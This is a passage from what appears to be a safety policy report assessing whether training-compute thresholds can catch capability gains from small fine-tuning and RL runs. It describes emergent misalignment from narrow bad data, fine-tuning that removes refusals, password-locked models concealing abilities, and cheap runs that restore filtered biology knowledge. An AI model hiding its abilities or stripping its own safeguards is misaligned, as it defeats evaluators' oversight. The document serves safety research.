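The s1 run was small by every measure. Its 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times in 315 steps. By the 6ND formula, that took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the total for this report's running example, a 1,000-example run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the run added compute equal to about 1.3 millionths of the original. It took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few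 tens of dollars.

Comparisons within each study are more informative than the headline gains. The three sets of 1,000 examples in the table match in number of examples and steps, yet the gain on AIME ranged from nothing to 23 points. Token counts do not explain the difference either. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest traces, and the model did worse overall than the one trained on the carefully selected set. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and produced no clear improvement. In the LIMO study, training on NuminaMath, which had more than 120 times as many examples as the selected set, made the model worse on both tests.

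The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's improvement amounts to seven more correct answers. The two studies' scores for the model before fine-tuning are ten points apart, at 26.7 and 16.5. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues normally used one. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that changing the batch size or hardware setup during testing could significantly alter a score, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long answer can change everything after it. The gains on MATH500, which has 500 problems, are more reliable. The score rose from 84.0 to 92.6 in the s1 study and from 79.4 to 94.8 in the LIMO study.

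Both teams argue that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues say fine-tuning "just activates" an existing ability to reason. Their data supports this, since only 53.6 percent of the training solutions were correct, so the model was probably learning a way of working more than a set of facts. Ye and colleagues tested the explanation by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME and 60.4 percent on MATH500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 percent for the newer model. They attribute the gap to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. A threshold calibrated on the older model could therefore be much too high for the newer one. Model size also matters, since models with 3 billion weights or fewer do not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning,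 according to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025).

Some of s1's improvement required no training. Muennighoff and colleagues made the fine-tuned model think for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". This raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent. Fine-tuning had made extra computation while answering more useful. The original model still performed worse than the fine-tuned one when they took its most common answer from up to 64 attempts.

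### Compute spent on the teacher

The training solutions in both studies came at least partly from stronger models. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote the reasoning traces for s1. Ye and colleagues collected solutions from human experts and several models, including DeepSeek R1, and chose the best. Training on a stronger model's solutions is distillation, and the counter records only the training, not the stronger model's work in producing the solutions.

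A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced its reasoning traces with new ones from DeepSeek R1, keeping the same 1,000 questions and training procedure. The score on AIME 2025, a test published after the original work, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Counting examples or steps would not have distinguished the two runs.

By the estimates given earlier, RL for R1-Zero, a close relative of the teacher model R1, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is some 25,000 times the compute of the s1 fine-tuning run, and it excludes the pretraining of the model on which R1 and R1-Zero are both based. R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so generating the 4.7 million tokens of traces takes 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to fine-tune s1 on them. A compute count that included generation but left out the teacher's training, as the European Commission's guidelines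 allow, would be only 8 percent higher than a count of the fine-tuning alone.

Selecting the data can take more compute than training on it. The s1 team generated traces totaling about 212 million tokens for all 59,029 questions, then kept only 1,000 of the questions. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts. If the model had made one 1,000-token attempt at each of 10 million problems, this first filter would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 30 times the compute of the s1 training run. Anyone who downloads the finished data set can train on it without repeating that work.

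Distillation also limits what an earlier assessment can establish. If evaluators had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the Gemini traces to find out how capable it could become, a better teacher would have made their results out of date within days, while the developer's counter for the model stayed at zero.

### One problem and two million attempts

RL can work without a teacher, because the model writes its own solutions and only the answers need checking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, which raised its MATH500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. RL on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one reached the same score.

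The number of examples understates how much training this run involved. At each stage, the software made 128 copies of the problem, had the model attempt each copy eight times, and used the 1,024 attempts for eight weight updates. With a second problem, a simple algebra question about wind pressure, MATH500 performance peaked after 1,860 stages, by which point the model had made 1.9 million attempts and received 14,880 updates. If every attempt had run to the limit of 3,072 tokens, the compute would have been about 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the reference model that the algorithm also used. That upper bound is 0.05 percent of pretraining compute, but it is 20 times the compute of the s1 run, on a model with about a twentieth as many weights.

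Much of the gain can come far sooner. Training on one number theory problem raised the model's score from 36.0 to 64.0 percent in only 20 stages, or 160 updates. This used no more than about six millionths of pretraining compute, even if every answer had the maximum length.

A developer could not have told from the training score how long the model would keep improving. Accuracy on the wind-pressure problem approached 100 percent before stage 100, but the average score across six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points by stage 1,540. For the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between stages 500 and 2,000. A developer who stopped counting stages once the model had learned its training data would have missed these gains.

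How much of the improvement was new mathematical ability is less clear. Wang and colleagues varied the reward for the wind-pressure problem to find out:

| Training signal | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| Standard training, data set's answer (12.8) | 74.8 |
| More accurate answer (12.7) | 73.4 |
| Wrong answer that the model sometimes gives (4) | 57.0 |
| Wrong answer that the model almost never gives (929,725) | 64.4 |
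| No reward for answers, only a term encouraging varied output | 63.4 |

The training in the last row produced about 70 percent of the gain without using any information about which answers were right. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from training on some problems to formatting. The original model sometimes repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space, or never gave a final answer in the required form. Training corrected this, and they found that the correction also explained a large part of the gain from the full data set.

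If formatting is the explanation, the starting score of 36.0 percent understated what the model could already do. A better prompt or a more lenient scoring program might have revealed the ability without any training. If a developer's evaluators had done this work, the measured jump would have been smaller and the update would have used up less of the safety buffer. Runs with the normal reward still scored about 10 points higher than runs without a usable one, and that difference is the better estimate of how much the model learned from the reward itself.

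Other researchers found that useless rewards produced large gains in Qwen mathematics models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing, in 2025, that random or incorrect rewards could substantially improve accuracy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes tests that include a reward decided by a coin toss and one given only for wrong answers.

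Researchers explain these results differently. Wu and colleagues point to contamination, meaning the model may have seen test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that RL can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model. Under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. This study used training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, but Qwen may still have seen the test problems.

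Contamination would make the gains less worrying, because recalling the answer to a published competition problem helps little with a new task. Evidence from other models suggests that some of the effect is specific to Qwen. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the wind-pressure problem alone, its MATH500 score rose only from 40.8 to 45.8 percent. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it less, to 43.2 percent. Across the two models, the size of the gain depended mainly on the model and little on the amount of training data.

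Some improvement also carried over to other subjects. After training on the geometry problem, Qwen's score on an easy set of school science questions rose from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one carefully chosen mathematics problem, and larger gains from a problem its authors wrote to combine several subjects. Because training in mathematics can change results in biology, separate counters for each subject would not be enough.

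### Adapters and thirteen trained numbers

Early evidence gave mixed support for exempting low-rank adapters from reassessment because they train so few weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of its earlier skills, against 0.617 for a model with an adapter. In mathematics, a model with an adapter of the same size lost almost as much of its earlier skill as the fully fine-tuned model, scoring 0.616 against 0.613.

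*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that training with adapters generally causes less loss of old skills than full fine-tuning, including when both fit the new task equally well. With a high learning rate, however, some adapters caused more loss than full fine-tuning did.

The finding that adapters learn less than full fine-tuning comes mainly from data sets too large for them. Thinking Machines found that an adapter learns as efficiently as full fine-tuning until it runs out of capacity, and then learns more slowly. Capacity depends on the adapter's *rank*, the width of its two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million trainable weights. Earlier work cited by Thinking Machines suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so this adapter could store about 6 million bits. Text usually contains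 about 1 bit per token that the model cannot already predict. By these estimates, the smallest adapter could memorise all 4.7 million tokens of the s1 data set.

RL needs even less adapter capacity. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had about ten times that many weights. Consistent with this estimate, rank-1 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning. The experiment used Llama rather than Qwen because Alibaba had pretrained Qwen on data that improved its mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what the model learned from RL.

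Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their adapter adds

UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

to each weight matrix. U, Σ and V come from the original matrix and stay fixed, as do the random matrices P₁ to P_u. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many layers can share them. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 numbers it reached 95. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 and 84 percent with the same numbers of trained weights.

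The run used more compute than the adapter's small size would suggest. The model went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, for 90,000 attempts in all. If an attempt averaged 300 tokens, generating the attempts (2ND) and training the adapter on them (4ND) took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.5 millionths of pretraining compute. A trigger based on the number of trained weights would therefore give a much lower reading than one based on FLOP.

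The 15-point gain on GSM8K depends on the untrained model's starting score. In a table of results from a different training set, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.2 percent, a figure from earlier work, and the version with 13 trained numbers at 91.8, a gain of less than 4 points. The harder tests provide better evidence. Across the table's six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3 percent to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers thus produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 percent.

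Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the researchers say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 percent of their best performance. If that trend continues, the size of an adapter will become an even poorer guide to its effect as models grow.

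### Emergent misalignment

Small training runs can also change a model's behavior without teaching it a new skill. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about subjects such as power and society. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it.

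*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adding a fixed pattern, taken from the model before this training, to the fine-tuned model's activations raised the honesty score above its original level but reduced the share of misaligned answers only to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent.

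Emergent misalignment is uneven, so a short behavioural test may miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that its strength varied between evaluation questions, and that the original model's activations on those questions helped predict its alignment scores after fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better in general. In their experiments, the data and the starting model were more useful for predicting misalignment than how training proceeded.

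Small fine-tuning runs can also weaken a model's refusals, as several studies cited by Greenblatt and colleagues have found.

A dangerous-capability assessment might not detect any of this, because a model can become more willing to cause harm without becoming more able to. The change still matters if the developer's case for safety relies on good behaviour. If evaluators judged a model capable of something dangerous but safe to release because it refused such requests, it could become unsafe without becoming more capable. Behavioural tests are much cheaper than a full capability assessment, so a developer could run them after every update, much as Anthropic's earlier policy required for models that customers had fine-tuned.

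### How low a threshold would have to be

No single counter ranks these runs by their effect. The table includes the estimates above, with upper bounds for the one-problem runs:

| Run | Distinct examples | Weight updates | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 315 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 millionths |
| One number theory problem, 20 stages | 1 | 160 | Up to 9.4 × 10¹⁷ | Up to 6 millionths |
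| One algebra problem, 1,860 stages | 1 | 14,880 | Up to 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | Up to 0.05% |
| Thirteen trained numbers | 7,500 | About 350 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 millionths |

(In the last row, the count of updates assumes batches of 64 problems, and the FLOP figure adds 2ND for generating text to 4ND for training an adapter.)

A developer would have to set its compute threshold at about 1.3 millionths of pretraining compute to catch the s1 run. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, that is 8.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the developer would have to do a full assessment after every second 1,000-example fine-tuning run. Even this threshold would miss a password-locked model that recovers its ability from one demonstration. No threshold high enough to be practical can guarantee by itself that a model below it has stayed within its safety buffer.

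A low threshold is less necessary if evaluators have already applied the best available training methods to the model. In the s1 study, going from 1,000 examples to 59,029 added little. An assessment that included training on the first 1,000 would have captured most of the gain, and a later run on similar data would have posed little additional risk. Such an assessment becomes outdated when a better teacher or training method appears, as happened with the R1 traces. A developer could therefore treat the release of a stronger teacher model as a reason to retest, even if its own model had received no further training.

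These experiments do not show how often ordinary product updates have such large effects, because the researchers were looking for them. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 examples from a pool almost 60 times as large, and a random selection from the same pool produced less than half of the gain on AIME. Wang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each test, and Morris and colleagues reported the best result from several learning rates. The researchers already knew that the password-locked models had a hidden ability. All the capability gains were in areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge, and none of the runs was meant to teach a dangerous skill.

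Updates that correct a model's tone or train it on customer-service conversations may usually have very little effect on dangerous capabilities, because the company making them is not searching for the thousand most effective examples. To find out, researchers would need to thoroughly test models before and after a representative sample of real updates.

That average matters less for models that other people can fine-tune. A malicious customer, or someone who has downloaded the weights, can look for the data with the largest effect and start from what others have already found. The s1 team, for example, published its model, data and code. The developer of a model that others can fine-tune therefore has to plan for the most effective small run anyone might try.

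## Experiments in which much training changed a model little

In most of the small runs described above, training brought out something the model could already do. A training counter should be more useful when a model has to learn something new, because learning a body of knowledge usually takes more data. In the clearest tests, researchers removed a subject from a model's pretraining data and then measured how much fine-tuning it took to teach the model that subject.

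### Models that never read the material

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter used a blocklist of terms and removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main pretraining phase. They tested the models on relatively harmless questions about subjects such as virology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not seem to affect their general knowledge.

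O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on scientific documents, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

One full fine-tuning run took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 0.055 percent of the pretraining compute. That is more than 400 times the share for the s1 run on 1,000 worked solutions, but close to the upper estimate for the RL run on one algebra problem. The RL run took a comparable number of updates and greatly improved a model's mathematics scores. Counters of steps or relative compute could therefore give similar readings for the fine-tuning run and the RL run. The most likely reason their effects differed is that the mathematics model already had much of the ability, while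 the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

It is less clear how much the filtered models had learned by the end. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result to mean that fine-tuning had restored the lost performance by then. They estimate that such a run costs about $50 if the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle, since the creators of their document collection and its test questions reported spending over $200,000.

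The topic of the training text mattered as much as the amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with ordinary Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material did not improve. A counter covering all training would have counted this run the same as the one on biology. But the same Wikipedia training quickly disabled safeguards added after pretraining, even though the text had nothing to do with biology.

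The filtered models also did well on the biology questions without further training when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A developer that gives such a model a search tool could therefore undo some of the effect of filtering while its training counter stays at zero. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool directly, which limits how much the model adds.

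### How much training restores a missing subject

Later experiments give very different estimates of the training needed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual medical tokens worked better than removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

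Those factors compare pretraining runs, but fine-tuning closed the gap with much less training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents, then counted how many tokens of medical articles a model needed in fine-tuning to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed only 100,000 tokens, equal to 0.0005% of its pretraining data.

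Glarou and Jaggi made the gap harder to close by adding suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Their largest model caught up with the version trained on unfiltered data after between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of fine-tuning, and this fine-tuning cost less than $80.

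| Experiment | Model weights | Training to catch up | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens | Up to 0.055% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25 to 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion | 100,000 tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |

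(The first row uses the reading by Maiwald and colleagues, and the token range in the second comes from the 6ND formula.)

Part of this spread comes from the choice of test. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while the other estimates are based on how well a model predicts text or sequences. A model may learn the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer medical questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one after fine-tuning equal to 0.08 percent of pretraining, eight times the amount it had needed to catch up at predicting articles. A developer who calibrates a counter on prediction loss could therefore set the threshold much lower than necessary.

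The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. In the filtering-only results in *DETER*, the share also fell with size, by a factor of about twelve from the smallest model to the largest. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size. They gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, whereas the other two teams gave larger models more, which may explain some of the disagreement. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so extrapolating a threshold to the leading models would be risky.

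Training on permitted data can also restore part of a missing ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-weight model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63 percent of the original gap on viral proteins in one set of tests and 33 percent in another. Training on Wikipedia text had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because the text is less related to the missing subject. A developer that counted only training on the dangerous subject would miss gains from closely related tasks.

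### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them. They started with a finished model, whereas filtering experiments start with one that was deliberately kept from learning certain material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong RL methods and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but can't build such a model from scratch.

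The researchers first used RL to remove the model's refusals. For biology, they then trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking exercises, in which the model had to break into a program or system to find hidden text.

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and the use of the browser, so new biological ability played a smaller part.

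The altered model was worse than OpenAI's o3 on three of the four main biology tests and one point better on the fourth. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data to target that weakness.

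Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The model improved slightly on professional-level exercises, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions and choosing among several possible next actions, but no method added more than four points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither altered version reached OpenAI's "High" risk level.

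Wallace and colleagues attribute the small cybersecurity gain to the extensive RL that gpt-oss had already been through. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and training on hacking exercises did little to correct them. This fits the idea that a model changes slowly once its developer has brought out most of what it can do.

The researchers also admit that their training data was small and their software simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have achieved more. They suggest that further pretraining, for example on the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out, could add more than RL did. However, OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been halved. Reducing the data on a subject evidently has much less effect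 than removing it.

### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

The gpt-oss result depended mainly on RL, and researchers disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities. Much of the disagreement concerns *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

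Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first in 10 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After RL, it solves the first in 60 percent of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After RL | 30% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, RL seems to have made the model five times better. With 100 attempts, the original model does much better than the trained one, because it can still occasionally solve the second problem. The training therefore helps users who take the first answer, but someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them automatically may prefer the original.

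### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own RL runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell as training continued.

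A model can guess a mathematics answer if it gets enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On one test, it had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. In contrast, a model distilled by training on DeepSeek R1's solutions beat the original at every number of attempts they tried.

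The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 method that runs RL for longer on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far training can go. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but its gains levelled off on others. If this is right, a short RL experiment can underestimate what a long run will add.

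Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics and tracked the problems it had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable, but more problems that had been solvable became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 on two other tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's level.

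Their evidence does not fully separate new abilities from ones the model already had but rarely showed. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. The distinction matters less to a developer worried about safety, because an attacker gains a lot if training turns a one-in-1,000 success into a reliable one.

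Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an RL run after which a model solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 20 before. The model still could not solve any of the ten problems it had failed before the run, and the team cancelled a longer run. The team had not tried ProRL's method, and 30 problems are too few to settle the question.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined RL with a little help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they chose about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions, and then continued with RL. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. About 60 worked solutions, followed by RL, were enough to extend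 what these models could solve.

### What a thorough assessment adds to a counter

If evaluators have already brought out everything a model can do, any later gain must come from acquiring new abilities. The b/r rule then gives a usable threshold, provided acquisition is slow and roughly predictable. But if the evaluators stopped early, a few hundred updates might bring out an ability they missed, and the same threshold could be far too high.

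Evaluators can get part of the way to this ideal by giving a model many attempts at each task. If Yue and colleagues are right, a model's pass@256 before RL is a rough ceiling on its pass@1 afterwards. In their experiments, the best RL methods still ended more than 40 points below that ceiling. A developer could compare the ceiling with its danger threshold before starting an RL run. However, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that RL can push a model past the ceiling, and the ceiling does not apply to distillation.

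The training data can provide evidence that tests don't. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the data and adding the best safeguards after pretraining gave broadly similar scores on ordinary tests, but the difference became clear once they fine-tuned the models. A developer that knows it filtered out a subject from the start has a reason to expect the model to learn it slowly, while one that trained the model to suppress the subject should expect the model to recover it quickly. Filters do miss some material, however, and Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

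Even with perfect elicitation, it is safer to assume that a model will learn a body of facts slowly than that it will learn a new combination of skills slowly. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit number to the end and to add three to the first digit. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that required both. After only one pass through 300 worked examples of the combination, one model solved 96 percent of those problems on the first attempt, another 75 percent and the third 19 percent.

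Many dangerous tasks also require several steps that a model may already be able to do separately. Testing each step on its own would help evaluators recognise when a little training might enable the model to combine them.

### When nobody can verify full elicitation

Qu's models also show that a failed test can reveal little about what a model will learn from further training. Before learning any combinations, each model had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, 64 for each of 150 problems. After 150 RL updates each, Google's Gemma model solved 48 percent of the problems on the first attempt, while the two Qwen models still solved none. Qu later found that Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL some successes to reinforce.

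An evaluator looking only at the test results could not have distinguished Gemma from the other two. After n failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 9,600 failures, that is one success in 3,200 attempts. At that rate, an RL run with 1.9 million attempts, like the one on a single algebra problem, would find about 600 successes. Success on dangerous tasks is even harder to rule out, because these tasks often need expert graders or long simulations, which limit evaluators to far fewer attempts.

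If nobody can verify full elicitation, the developer has to reserve part of its safety buffer for what the evaluators missed. Let b be the buffer as before, u the largest hidden gain that the developer considers plausible, and r the rate of acquisition. The threshold becomes

(b − u) / r

For example, suppose a model scores 20 points below a danger threshold and gains at most 4 points per 100 million tokens of a given kind of training. With perfect elicitation, the developer could allow 500 million tokens before retesting. If the evaluators might have missed 8 points, the limit falls to 300 million. If they might have missed 20, no limit is low enough, because the model may already be at the danger threshold.

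The developer therefore needs an estimate of u. It could hide a known ability in a copy of the model, as in the password-locking experiments, and see how much of it the evaluators recover without being told what to look for. It could also give separate teams different elicitation methods and compare their results. Neither approach gives a firm upper limit, because a planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one, and all the teams may lack the same data or technique. O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs can only give a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case.

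A developer that cannot put a convincing limit on u could run a short capability test soon after starting any new kind of training. The s1 run and the run on one number theory problem produced their large gains within a few hundred updates, so an early test would probably catch similar cases. If scores have barely changed by then, relying on a counter becomes more reasonable for the rest of the run. But a skill that the model very rarely uses successfully at first may improve only after the early test.

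## Released models that share a similar base

Most of the experiments described so far used open models far smaller than the leading ones. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed how well the base models for many of their releases predicted text after pretraining, which allows a rougher comparison among their own products. Some of these releases had almost equally good bases but very different capability scores, so most of the difference in scores must come from later training or from how people run the models.

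The companies released the figures during an argument about how to limit the most advanced AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for safety standards shared between developers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures and argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

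### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over n tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

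loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the correct token.

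OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic used its own data and units, so its losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.

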